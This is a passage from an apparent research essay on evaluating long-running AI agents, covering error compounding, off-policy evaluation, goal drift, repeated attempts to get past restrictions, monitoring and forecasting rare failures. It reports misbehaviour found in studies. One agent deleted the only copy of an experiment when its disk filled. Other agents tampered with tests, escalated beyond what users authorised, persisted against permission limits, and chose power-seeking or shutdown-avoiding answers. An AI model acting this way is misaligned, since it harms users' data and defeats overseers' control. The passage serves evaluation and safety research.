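Later work has weakened the case that copying a teacher must scale badly with task length. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) examined learners trained with logarithmic loss, a common training objective that heavily penalises a learner for giving the teacher's choice a low probability. If the teacher always makes the same choice in the same situation and the learner uses one set of rules throughout the run, the learner's expected shortfall relative to the teacher, for a given number of demonstrations, grows only linearly with the length of the task. Quadratic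 growth can still occur if the teacher chooses partly at random. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the learner did not fall further behind the teacher on longer tasks.

Their theory assumes that the learner can represent the teacher's behaviour exactly, and it concerns how many demonstrations the learner needs. It doesn't remove the danger for a learner that already has an error rate of *e* in familiar situations and has never practised in unfamiliar ones.

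Today's agents encounter the consequences of their own mistakes during training. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes reinforcement learning on language models as almost entirely "on-policy", meaning that the model learns from attempts it has just made itself. But those attempts take place in the developer's training environments. In a customer's code base, the agent can still face a new combination of its own errors and someone else's software.

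The milder bound gives testers another reason not to rely on prepared starting states. Tests that use them measure the agent's error rate in situations similar to the teacher's, rather than in those the agent creates for itself.

Records of real agents show that mistakes cluster. In the software-engineering runs that *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* examined, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. For agents operating a computer through a terminal, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Taken at face value, these rates imply that a streak of errors lasts about 1.7 steps in software engineering and 2.4 in terminal use, far shorter than the endless streak in the worst case. However, a streak can end without the run recovering. Once an agent had made a mistake, it failed the task 69.5% of the time, and most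 failed runs ended on a step that looked correct by itself.

Some of this clustering may not be caused by path dependence. An agent makes more mistakes of every kind on a hard task, so a wrong step is partly a sign that the task is hard. Experiments can separate the two explanations only if they change the agent's history and keep the task the same.

How often agents recover seems to depend on the feedback they get. The software-engineering agents overlooked their own mistakes in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time, which the preprint attributes to failing tests and error messages that revealed the missed mistakes. The computer-use agents usually noticed that something was wrong, but they solved only 19% of their tasks. The benchmarks were different, so feedback may not explain the whole gap. If it explains much of the gap, an agent that recovers well in a test environment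 with thorough automatic checks may recover badly at a company that has few.

None of these results lets a developer calculate the failure rate of a 1,000-step run from that of a 10-step run. Chen and colleagues list it as an open question whether any general theory can predict reliability over long horizons.

### Why old logs cannot stand in for new runs

A company that has already deployed an agent may have a million records of real runs, which come from real users and cost nothing more to collect. They are an imperfect guide to how a new model would behave, because the old model's actions shaped them. In some of those runs, the new model would have acted differently and ended up in different situations.

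Statisticians have a correction for this called importance sampling. It gives more weight to the runs that the new model would have been more likely to produce, and less to the others. The environment's factors in *P*(*τ*) are the same for both models and cancel out, which leaves one ratio per step:

weight = Π *M*new(*a*ₜ | *H*ₜ) / *M*old(*a*ₜ | *H*ₜ).

The weighted result is correct on average, provided the old model had some chance of taking any action the new one might take. But the weights vary more as runs get longer, until a few runs largely determine the result.

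Suppose that at each step the old model chooses between two actions with equal probability, while the new model chooses one of them 66% of the time. The ratio of the new model's probability to the old model's averages 1, and its second moment, the average of its square, is about 1.1. If the steps are independent, the second moments multiply, so the weight of a 10-step run has a second moment of 1.1^10, or about 2.6. For 100 steps it is about 13,800. Dividing the number of logged runs by this figure roughly estimates how many runs from the new model would be as informative as the logs.

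| Steps per run | Second moment of the weight | What a million old runs are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.6 | 386,000 new runs |
| 100 | 13,800 | 73 new runs |
| 200 | 190 million | less than one new run |

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018) named this problem the "curse of horizon" in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* and found a way around it for some systems. In their example, states are arranged in a circle, and one policy tends to move clockwise while another tends equally strongly to move counterclockwise. The two policies produce very different trajectories, but in the long run they visit each state equally often. An analyst who weights individual visits to a state instead of whole trajectories needs only one ratio at a time.

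That works because the state contains everything that affects what happens next, and both policies keep returning to the same states. A language-model agent reads its whole history, and histories almost never repeat. In *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang and Li (2015) analysed the case where the state is the full history. They proved a lower limit on the variance of any method that gives the right answer on average from logs alone. The limit is a sum over steps, and each term contains the squared product of all the ratios up to that step, multiplied by how much the outcome still depends on the environment's next response. If the first few responses settle whether a run ends in harm, the later terms are zero and old logs may remain useful. If a response at step 90 can still change the outcome, the limit includes the squared product of all the ratios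 up to that step.

The problem becomes easier if analysts can treat different histories as the same state. As with grouping in test coverage, they have to know that the new model behaves alike across each group. Another common refinement is to weight each step's result by only the ratios up to that step. But Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019) found in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* that neither this refinement nor weighting by state is guaranteed to reduce the variance in runs of limited length.

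The effect is severe for language models in practice. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) measured the ratios on four agent benchmarks. When the researchers replaced half of the new agents' actions with random ones, the weights of the logged runs ranged over roughly 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. Random actions make the agents differ more than two successive models normally would, but the tasks were also much shorter than a day's work. Plain importance sampling tended to rank the worse agents first, and its performance rankings had an average correlation of −0.61 with the true ones.

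They instead train a simulator on the old logs and let the new agent act inside it. The simulator's rankings correlated positively with the true ones in all six comparisons, with an average correlation of 0.82. But five of those comparisons involved only five versions of an agent each, and the uncertainty was large. In one, the 95% interval ran from −0.91 to 1. The method ranks agents by how well they do their tasks and isn't meant to estimate the rate of rare harm accurately. Errors in the simulator can still build up from step to step.

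Neither method can recover information missing from the logs. If the old agent never edited a test to make it pass, the logs contain no record of how users, colleagues or other programs responded to such an edit, and a simulator would have to generate those responses without recorded examples. Replaying part of a real conversation and then letting the new model continue avoids the reweighting, but the remaining recorded replies stop being valid as soon as the new model acts differently from the old one.

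### Changes that cannot be undone

Running the new agent in the real environment would show what it does there, but some of its actions may do permanent damage. In the earlier table, if the agent has a 20% chance of recovering at each step, its chance of being off track at any given moment levels off at about 0.5%. If mistakes are permanent, that chance keeps rising and reaches 63% after 1,000 steps.

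Whether an action is reversible often depends on when it happens. The invoice agent can undo a recalculation of a year of stored totals by restoring the old ones from a backup, but not after the shop has emailed corrected invoices to customers or deleted the backup to save money. A test that checks each type of action once, at the start of a run, will miss this.

An audit in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* found 65 unsafe actions. None were necessary for the task, and 75% were irreversible. In 97% of cases the agent acknowledged no risk. One agent, assigned to build a software project, ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of an experiment that had been running for weeks. The benchmark still scored the run as solved. The count of 65 is approximate because the two AI judges that assessed the actions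 disagreed more about safety than about other questions.

The agent deleted the experiment because the disk was full, so it might not have done so in a shorter run. Many of the other unsafe actions also came late, when the agent was running short of some resource. A test on a fresh machine with plenty of space gives the agent no reason to delete anything. To find out what it does when space runs out, testers have to fill the disk deliberately or let the run continue until the agent fills it.

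Testers normally restore the environment after each run to keep runs comparable and prevent damage from accumulating, but real users rarely do. If run B leaves behind a broken tax export and a misleading note, next month's agent starts with both. The next run then depends on the last one, even though each has its own task and history. Backups and sandboxes make more mistakes reversible, which lowers *c* in the bound above even if the agent makes as many mistakes as before.

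### Repeated attempts at an obstacle

An agent that works for days can also try many times to get past something that blocks it, such as a permission it lacks. The chance that at least one try succeeds grows with each try, just as the risk of a harmful mistake grows with each step. If each try has an independent 1% chance, the overall chance is 3% after three tries, 10% after ten and 95% after 300. A tester who stops each run after ten tries will therefore usually conclude that the restriction holds, even though a customer's agent that keeps trying overnight will usually get past it.

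If an agent's attempts to get past a restriction aren't independent, persistence may make no difference. For example, 1% of the computers the agent uses might have a badly configured restriction that fails at the first attempt, while the other 99% have one that never fails. The agent's chance of success on a given computer would then still be 1% after 300 attempts. To tell whether attempts are independent, testers need some long sequences of attempts on the same computer.

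In practice, the chance probably changes from one try to the next. Repeating a command usually gets the same refusal, and repeated actions were among the most common errors in the runs described above. Each new approach adds a new chance, and an informative error message may raise the chance for the next one, but the agent may also run out of ideas. To predict the risk, developers need to know how many different approaches an agent tries before it gives up or asks for help, which a short test can't show.

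Each try also gives a monitoring system another chance to notice. Suppose that each failed try has a 5% chance of alerting someone who stops the run. The agent's overall chance of getting through then falls from 95% to about 17%, however long it is willing to continue. Monitoring helps only if the alert comes in time to stop the agent and the person acts on it. A monitor that reads the records the next morning would find the evidence after the agent had finished.

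### People and other agents who react

The examples so far involve environments that respond to the agent in a fixed way, such as a file system or a test program. The responses of people and other agents also depend on their own histories. If the invoice agent asks whether it may change the older test, one developer might ask why and another might tell it to do whatever gets the job done. The second answer becomes part of the agent's history, and the agent may apply it fifty steps later to a test the developer never had in mind.

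Jiang and Li tried their method on records of messages to potential donors, each covering 22 steps. Nobody could know how the donors would have answered different messages, so Jiang and Li fitted a simulator to the data and treated its results as the truth. This was enough to compare statistical methods, but not to show how real donors would have reacted to a new approach. Testers who use a language model to play the customer have the same problem unless they check its replies against those of real customers.

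Other agents can spread a mistake. Suppose four agents share a code base and a set of notes, and each has a 0.1% chance per step of writing something false in the notes. Over 100 steps, a single agent has a 9.5% chance of doing so at least once, but the chance that at least one of the four does is 33%. All four may then act on the false note. The other agents may also catch a mistake that its author would have missed, so adding agents can make a system more or less reliable, and testing one agent at a time won't show which.

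Old logs are also less reliable because people react differently as they get used to an agent. The environment's factors cancel out of the weights only if the environment responds to both models in the same way. Suppose developers check every edit carefully in the first weeks and catch nine in ten bad ones, but catch only half once they trust the agent. Five times as many bad edits will then reach customers, even if the agent makes no more of them than before.

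## Controlled experiments on long runs

Experiments can show whether an agent's earlier steps cause its later mistakes or the task is just hard. Researchers give a model the same task with a different history, or a longer version of the same task, and compare what it does next.

### Feedback over several rounds

Pan, Jones and colleagues (2024) ran early experiments of this kind in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*. In one, a model repeatedly revised its social network posts using feedback on how engaging they were. The posts became more engaging but also more toxic, although nobody had asked for toxicity. In another, agents that ran into errors while carrying out a user's request kept trying new approaches, some of which went beyond what the user had authorised. A test that scores only the first answer to each prompt ends before these side effects build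 up.

Each extra round made the history longer and changed its content, so adding rounds can't show whether length or content matters. Later experiments varied the two separately.

### Models that read their own mistakes

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues gave models a simple task that didn't require them to plan or recall facts. Each model received a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of common five-letter words. In every turn it received one word, looked up the number and added it to a running total. Any decline over a long run therefore had to come from repeating the same simple step.

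The researchers tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the run went on, so a constant risk of error does not fully explain the failures.

To test whether the models were struggling with the length of the text or the mistakes in it, the researchers replaced each model's earlier answers with others in the same format, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured how often the model updated the total correctly at turn 100. With no errors in the history, the models still did worse than at turn 1, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors increased.

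Increasing model size reduced the effect of length but not the effect of earlier errors. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but became less accurate as the errors in it increased. Sinha and colleagues call this "self-conditioning". Their explanation is that language models learn to produce a likely continuation of a text, and a string of wrong answers is most likely to be followed by another wrong answer.

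Reasoning models did not show the effect. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering each turn were equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all correct. Their training may have taught them to look for the right answer instead of continuing the pattern, or earlier turns may have had less influence because the reasoning had been removed from them. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. In non-reasoning models, removing earlier turns from the context reduced the effect, while asking the model to check its own answers helped only partly.

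This should reassure developers whose agents run on reasoning models about mistakes that exist only as text, but not about mistakes that have already changed the agent's environment. Keeping a running total also involves no choice of action. Sinha and colleagues also report self-conditioning in more realistic benchmarks, including simulated household tasks and online shopping, but they say that improvement on their own task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

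### Agents that lose track of their goal

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether an agent that has spent a long time on one goal can return to another. The agent managed a simulated investment fund, with the main goal of minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. The researchers instructed it to maximise profit until the fund reached a certain size, then sell the high-emission shares and pursue the main goal. They varied the length of the profit phase up to 64 simulated quarters and then observed the agent for ten more. They ran each setting with 20 random seeds.

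They measured drift in two ways. Drift through action is the percentage of the available budget that an undisturbed agent invests in low-emission companies, minus the percentage that the tested agent invests in them. If the undisturbed agent invests 80% and the tested agent invests 60%, the score is 0.2. Drift through inaction is the percentage of the final portfolio held in high-emission companies, again compared with the undisturbed agent.

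Longer profit phases led to more drift in all four models, but the amounts differed greatly. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift through action in any of its 240 runs. Even after 64 quarters, or more than 90,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), its only drift was keeping slightly too many of its old shares. The other models also drifted more through inaction than through action. A test that measured only what the agents bought would have missed the drift through inaction.

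Length alone explained little of this drift. When the researchers replaced the whole profit phase with a single repeated token, keeping the text the same length, drift was mostly much lower. When they replaced the agent's messages and tool results with random strings, drift increased with the number of such messages. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their own earlier behaviour, although most of the correlations behind this interpretation weren't statistically significant.

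The researchers also swapped histories between models. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it took over a run that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had begun, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet started to drift through action when it took over runs from GPT-4o mini. Most of these differences weren't significant either, but this is the right design for detecting path dependence, because only the history changes while the model and the remaining task stay the same.

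The wording of the instructions also affected drift. In a separate experiment without a profit phase, the agents received emails and news articles that argued against their assigned goal. When the instructions only stated the goal, drift scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.93. Adding that this was the agent's only goal reduced drift significantly for every model, but did not prevent drift when agents had to switch goals.

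These models date from 2024. Few real agents face two directly opposed goals with steady pressure to abandon one. Arike and colleagues advise against using their simulation to compare newer models, because the best model they tested hardly drifted.

### Why one run is a poor guide to the next

Vending-Bench (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) puts an agent in charge of a simulated vending machine business, where it has to order stock, set prices and cover a daily fee. The strongest models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong. Agents misread delivery schedules or forgot orders, and they rarely recovered. These failures had no clear connection with when the model's context filled up. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), a paper on agents that stray from their goals, cites the benchmark as evidence that even capable models can fail catastrophically over runs of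 more than 20 million tokens.

When results vary this much, a tester who does only a few runs can easily miss the failures. If a model ruins its business in one run out of five, a set of three runs will include no failures about half the time.

Results can be more consistent for a whole group. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) set up five simulated towns, each with ten agents, and ran each town for 15 days. The towns had the same rules and starting conditions, and only the models differed. The agents could talk, trade, vote on rules, steal, fight and set fire to buildings. An agent died if it ran out of energy or if the others voted to remove it.

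| Model behind the agents | Alive after 15 days | Violence | Self-government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | None | Strong |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | Extreme | Moderate |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | Extreme | Low |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | Low | None |
| A mixture of all four | 3 of 10 | Medium | Fragile |

Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration several times. The numbers varied, but each kind of town developed in broadly the same way every time. Testers may therefore be able to predict roughly how a group of agents will turn out, even if they can't predict the course of any single run. The towns also diverged visibly within the first week, so testers might be able to make such predictions early, though the study didn't test this.

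Agents in the mixed town behaved differently from agents running the same model in a single-model town, so a developer can't tell by testing only its own agent how it will act among agents from other companies. But the towns gave agents dedicated tools for punching, theft and arson, which office agents don't normally have. The table shows how strongly other agents can affect an agent's behaviour, but it is of little use for estimating how often agents at work would harm each other.

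Early assumptions can also cause a run to fail. In *UltraHorizon*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked agents to discover hidden rules by experiment. In one environment, the agent explores a grid containing five letters, each with a secret effect on its score or energy, then reports what each letter does. Runs averaged more than 60 tool calls in the standard setting and more than 400 in the longest. All five models scored below human participants. Luo and colleagues attribute many of the failures to "in-context locking", in which an agent fixes on a pattern early in the run and doesn't revise it.

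They also compared runs of a fixed length with runs in which the agent decided when to stop. When the agent decided, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained about 4 points in two of the three environments, while Qwen3-235B lost 6.4 points in the third. In an environment about alien genetics, DeepSeek-V3 made about 12 tool calls instead of 71 and scored slightly higher. A tester who fixes the number of steps therefore doesn't learn whether an agent stops too early, which matters to customers who let the agent decide when to stop.

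Luo and colleagues varied the number of letters from one to five to see whether length was the problem. Scores fell as the number rose, but each extra letter adds a rule to discover as well as more steps, so the lower scores might only reflect more work. The harness also discarded the earliest messages once there were more than 200, so in the longest runs an agent could lose its first observations. Chen and colleagues found in their survey that the harness, not the model, often limits how long a task an agent can complete.

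### Harder tasks or just longer ones

A longer task offers more chances to fail even if no step is harder than the one before. Ord (2025), in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, showed that this could be enough to explain the results on METR's tasks. In his model, an agent has the same risk of failing in every minute that a human would need for the task. Its chance of success is then

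*P*(success) = 2^(−*t*/*h*),

where *t* is the length of the task and *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon. Each additional *h* halves the chance of success, just as each half-life halves the amount of a radioactive substance. The 80% horizon is about a third of *h*, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Earlier steps don't affect the risk of later ones, except that a single failure is enough to fail the whole task.

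Sinha and colleagues give the equivalent formula for steps. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, the number of steps an agent can complete with probability *s* is

*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*).

They use the formula as an illustration, since their own experiment found that *p* isn't constant, but it shows how little a short test can reveal. When they gave models a whole list of words to add up in a single turn, GPT-5 could handle 2,176 words with 80% accuracy and Claude Sonnet 4 could handle 432. By the formula, GPT-5 makes one error in about 9,750 steps and Claude Sonnet 4 makes one in about 1,940. Both models would probably get a perfect score on a test of 100 separate steps, although GPT-5 can handle a list about five times as long.

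The constant-risk model doesn't fit every agent. Given Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon, constant risk implies an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR's estimate is 27 minutes. On METR's curve, the success rate falls faster at first than constant risk implies and more slowly later.

A mixture of easy and hard tasks can make agents appear to become safer as a run goes on, even if they don't. If half of all tasks carry a 50% risk of failure per hour and the other half carry 5%, the agent completes 72.5% of one-hour tasks. If that rate applied to every hour, it would complete 4% of ten-hour tasks. It actually completes 30%, nearly all of them of the easier kind. A mixture could also hide a risk that rises during each run, so the success curve for a whole suite isn't enough to determine whether agents get worse as they go.

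To settle it, testers need to know how well the same agent performs each part of the task separately. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) proposes the following comparison.

1. Testers divide the task into stages and decide in advance what counts as completing each one.
2. They start the agent just before each stage, with the earlier stages already done correctly, and measure its success rate *q*ᵢ.
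3. They multiply these rates to get the expected success rate for the whole task.
4. They let the agent attempt the whole task from the beginning and record the observed success rate.
5. They calculate the "horizon residual", ln(expected / observed).

In the paper's example, a coding agent has to make four repairs and has an 80% chance of succeeding at each when it starts from a clean state. Its expected success rate for all four is 0.8^4, or 41%. If it actually succeeds 10% of the time, the residual is 1.41, which means its success rate is about a quarter of what its performance on the separate repairs predicts. A residual of zero means the extra chances to fail explain the whole decline. A negative residual means the agent does better in the full run than predicted, perhaps because it can go back and correct earlier mistakes.

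The estimate needs a fair amount of data. With *m*ᵢ runs of each stage and *m*₀ runs of the whole task, its variance is roughly

Σ (1 − *q*ᵢ) / (*m*ᵢ*q*ᵢ) + (1 − *P*) / (*m*₀*P*),

where *P* is the observed success rate and all runs are independent. With 100 runs of each repair and 100 full runs, the 95% interval in the example extends from about 0.8 to 2.0. The agent could be doing anywhere from two to eight times worse than expected. If the agent almost never completes the full task, the second term becomes so large that the residual is useless.

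Testers can also find which stages the shortfall appears in. If *r*ᵢ is the success rate at stage *i* among full runs that passed all earlier stages, the residual is the sum of ln(*q*ᵢ/*r*ᵢ) over the stages. The stage with the largest term isn't necessarily where the error was made. For example, the invoice agent may fail at the tax export because it changed the rounding several stages earlier. To find the cause, testers have to change one thing and measure again. They could, for instance, clear the agent's text history but keep its files.

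Peng and colleagues propose this method but do not apply it, and they found no published study that carries out every step. The closest evidence comes from software benchmarks that compare agents starting each job from correct code with agents continuing from their own earlier work.

| Benchmark and measure | Starting from correct code | Continuing from own work |
|---|---|---|
| ChainSWE, average success per bug | 58.9% | 36.5% |
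| SWE-Milestone, overall score | about 80% or more | 38.0% at best |
| SWE-Milestone, one agent on one code base | 93.2% | 21.1% |

ChainSWE is the more useful of the two for this question. It contains 304 bugs in 100 chains, and the figures are averages per bug. If an agent's earlier changes did not affect its chance of fixing each bug, the average would be the same in both columns, however long the chains were. The drop of 22 percentage points suggests that agents' earlier changes made later bugs harder to fix. The SWE-Milestone scores are harder to interpret, because nobody has combined the separate scores into a prediction for the continuous runs.

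In ChainSWE, 318 of the 663 failures later in a chain were on bugs that the same systems had solved when starting from correct code. Chance could account for many of these, because an agent that fixes a bug in 59% of attempts will sometimes fail on one that it has solved before.

The trajectory study *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* supports the view that agents' earlier steps cause problems later in a run. Two AI judges sorted 6,967 mistakes into fresh ones and consequences of earlier ones. Fresh mistakes made up 58% of the total in the first third of a run and 39% in the last third. That fits path dependence better than constant risk, although the judges often disagreed about which mistakes were fresh, with agreement of 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. About 43% of failed runs had no single decisive mistake, so one early mistake can explain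 only some failures.

The study also found that in 38.5% of runs with a mistake, the agent never noticed the first one. If nothing in the environment signalled a problem, it noticed only about one time in seven. This helps explain how an agent that performs each stage well can still do badly on the whole task. But the runs were recorded on standard benchmarks and averaged 10 to 33 steps, depending on the field. None had more than about 200, so they can't show whether the same proportions hold for work that takes days.

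Ord's model may still describe METR's tasks well enough to forecast success rates. But when an agent builds on its own work, the comparisons are evidence against the assumption that its risk stays constant. How much of the decline comes from history is still uncertain, because the answer depends on how testers set up the separate stages. A clean start gives the agent correct code, but it may also shorten the text the agent has to read, reveal where the problem lies and provide a fresh time budget. Peng and colleagues point out that two reasonable set-ups could give residuals with opposite signs, in which case they would draw no conclusion.

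Scoring errors can also be large enough to hide a small residual. In one audit that Peng and colleagues cite, an AI reviewer disagreed with the automatic score in 1.4% of runs when researchers had written the checks by hand, and in 32.4% when the checks came from existing code projects.

Simple comparisons between long runs can mislead in other ways. On SWE-Marathon, a benchmark of large software projects, none of the 71 runs in which the harness condensed the agent's history succeeded, compared with 8.9% of the others. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but a harness condenses the history when a run has gone on for a long time, and many of those runs may already have been failing. Only an experiment that condenses the history in some runs but not in otherwise identical ones could show whether condensing does harm.

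### Runs that never reach the test

An agent can also fail before it reaches the part of the task the testers care about. Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Success*, built a security task to test memory. The agent had to find a piece of information, take 2, 8 or 20 more actions, and then use the information to finish the task.

Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 5 of 15 runs. In nine of the ten failed runs, it never found the information it needed to remember, so those failures are not evidence of a poor memory. It succeeded in five of the six runs in which it did find the information.

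In the failed runs, the agent seemed to be looking in the wrong place. To test this, Shao and colleagues ran the version with 8 intermediate actions in 92 new environments. In each environment, they gave the agent a hint about where to look in one run and an irrelevant message of the same length in another. They then repeated the experiment unchanged with a newer model, Gemini 3.7 Flash.

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
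|---|---|---|
| Found the information, with the hint | 95.4% | 79.1% |
| Found the information, with the irrelevant message | 65.5% | 98.9% |
| Finished the task, with the irrelevant message | 64.4% | 44.0% |
| Finished after finding the information, all runs | 97.6% | 36.1% |

The hint helped the older model but hindered the newer one. The newer model nearly always found the information without help but usually failed later, and the study didn't establish why. The two models failed in different parts of the task, so anyone who compared only their final success rates would have wrongly concluded that the newer model had more of the same weakness.

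The first small experiment also poorly predicted the results of the larger study. With 8 intermediate actions and no message, the older model found the information in one of its first five runs, but in about 72% of runs in the larger study. Five runs per setting are common when runs are long and expensive, and so few runs can easily give a wrong impression of where an agent struggles.

Two other tasks in the study failed as tests. One was meant to show how agents respond to two unclear results in a row, but none of the 20 runs got that far because the agents switched to another approach after the first. The other tested whether agents recover when their preferred approach fails. All 30 runs succeeded, which confirmed that the models could do the task but showed no difference between them.

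Safety tests have the same weakness. Suppose the invoice agent completes 300 runs without tampering with a failing test, but a test failed in only 120 of them. With 120 relevant runs, the upper bound on the rate of tampering after a test fails is 2.5% instead of 1%. Developers can avoid this mistake by recording how many runs reached the situation they meant to study.

### From experiments to ordinary use

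A controlled experiment can measure how an agent behaves after a particular history, but not how often that history occurs in real use. Sinha and colleagues, for example, tested some histories made up entirely of wrong answers. If the error rates in the trajectory study stayed the same throughout a run, about 5% of steps would be wrong in software engineering and 11% in terminal work. Mistakes come in clusters, so some stretches of a run will be much worse, but a history full of errors is still an extreme case.

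The settings are also simpler than those in which people use agents. Arike and colleagues could measure drift automatically because every share belonged to one of two groups. At a real company, a manager might change the goal halfway through, and an observer might be unable to tell whether the agent had drifted or correctly understood the new priorities. None of these experiments had an agent work with real customers for several weeks, during which people could come to rely on it, correct it or stop checking its work.

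Results can also go out of date quickly. Reasoning removed the self-conditioning effect in the Qwen3 models, and the effect of Shao and colleagues' hint reversed after one new model generation. A developer relying on such findings has to repeat the experiments with the model and harness it plans to release.

The experiments also detect only large effects. Shao and colleagues needed about 90 pairs of runs to find differences of 20 to 30 percentage points. Smaller differences in the rate of serious harm would matter far more. Suppose tests of a task's separate stages predict that 1% of full runs will cause harm, and the true rate is 2%. Even if the prediction had no uncertainty, testers would need about 750 full runs for a 95% interval around the observed rate to exclude it. They would need about 7,700 to distinguish a true rate of 0.2% from a predicted 0.1%.

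## Searching for rare failures before release

The run counts so far assume that testers start every run from the beginning and wait to see what happens, which is an inefficient way to find rare failures. If an agent deletes a customer's only backup once in a million runs, it won't come close to doing so in nearly all of the test runs. Testers could instead concentrate on the runs most likely to end in harm. This is the best reply to the argument from numbers, because a well-directed search may need only a few thousand runs however many trajectories are possible.

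Testers can direct the search for rare failures by extrapolating from small risks to larger ones, branching from runs that have already come close to harm, or having another AI agent try to provoke failures.

### Extrapolating from small risks

A model that refuses a dangerous request in a test might still comply once in 10,000 tries. Testers who collect only one answer per request can't tell such a request from one that the model would always refuse. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these differences between requests to predict what will happen when a model receives far more requests than it did in testing. They call the chance that a request produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability, *p*. Their method has five steps.

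1. Testers draw a sample of requests, say 1,000, from the same source as the requests the model will receive after release.
2. They estimate *p* for each request, either by collecting many answers or by calculating the probability that the model gives to one particular harmful text.
3. They convert each *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
4. They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high.
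5. They extend the line to the more extreme requests they expect in a larger set.

If *Q*(*n*) is the elicitation probability that only one request in *n* reaches, the straight line implies

−ln *Q*(*n*) = *C* × *n*^(−*c*),

where *C* and *c* are constants fitted to the data. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples, gives some reason to expect this pattern.

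For example, suppose the worst of 100 requests has a one-in-a-million chance of producing harm, and the worst of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. The number of zeros has fallen by a third, from six to four. According to the formula, the number falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in requests.

| Number of requests | Chance of harm from the worst one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 (measured) |
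| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 (forecast) |

A developer who collected a single answer to each of the 1,000 requests would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the risk from the worst request among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but some misses were large enough to bring the average error to a factor of about 50. The forecasts underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

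Most of these experiments used the probability of one fixed sentence, which is quick to calculate but leaves out every other way of giving the same instructions. In a smaller experiment, the researchers collected at least 100 full answers to each request. They used these to predict whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time, and were right three times out of four.

Researchers also tested the method on misaligned choices, such as seeking power or avoiding being switched off. They gave a model multiple-choice questions under up to 100,000 different system prompts, the standing instructions a developer writes for an application. The method did only slightly better than the bell curve on the questions where developers most need a forecast, those where no prompt in the test sample had yet made the harmful answer the more likely one. Its average error on these questions was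 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the bell curve.

All of these experiments concern single answers. A long run has no fixed text whose probability testers could calculate, because the environment's replies also affect the outcome and the same harm can happen in many ways. Testers would have to estimate each task's risk by running it repeatedly. Running each of 1,000 tasks 100 times, at 16 hours a run, would take 1.6 million agent-hours. Even then, testers could fit a line only if at least ten tasks produced a failure.

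The method looks more practical for a single decision. Testers could take 1,000 recorded runs of the invoice agent, stop each when the tax export test fails, and have the agent choose its next action a hundred times. They could then forecast how likely the agent is to tamper with the test after the worst history in 100,000. Each sample requires only one step instead of a whole run, but the method misses harm that builds up over several steps that each look acceptable.

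The forecasts also assume that requests in testing come from the same source as requests in real use. Jones and colleagues suggest sampling from past requests or a small trial release, but they acknowledge that people may use a more capable model in new settings and that attackers may adapt to it.

### Branching from runs that come close

Engineers who estimate very small failure probabilities often use a method called splitting. *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (2015) traces it to the 1950s. It breaks a rare event into stages that are each fairly common once the previous one has happened. *Multilevel branching splitting algorithm for estimating rare event probabilities* (2016) describes the stages as gateways to the rare event. With three stages, *B*₁, *B*₂ and harm itself,

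*P*(harm) = *P*(*B*₁) × *P*(*B*₂ | *B*₁) × *P*(harm | *B*₂).

Suppose the invoice agent fills the disk in 1% of runs. In 1% of those runs it starts deleting files it didn't create, and in 1% of those it deletes the only backup of last year's invoices. The backup is lost in one run out of a million.

1. They launch 1,000 runs. The disk fills up in about ten, and they save the complete state of each at that moment.
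2. They launch 100 continuations from each of the ten saved states. In about ten of these 1,000 continuations, the agent starts deleting other people's files, and the testers save those states too.
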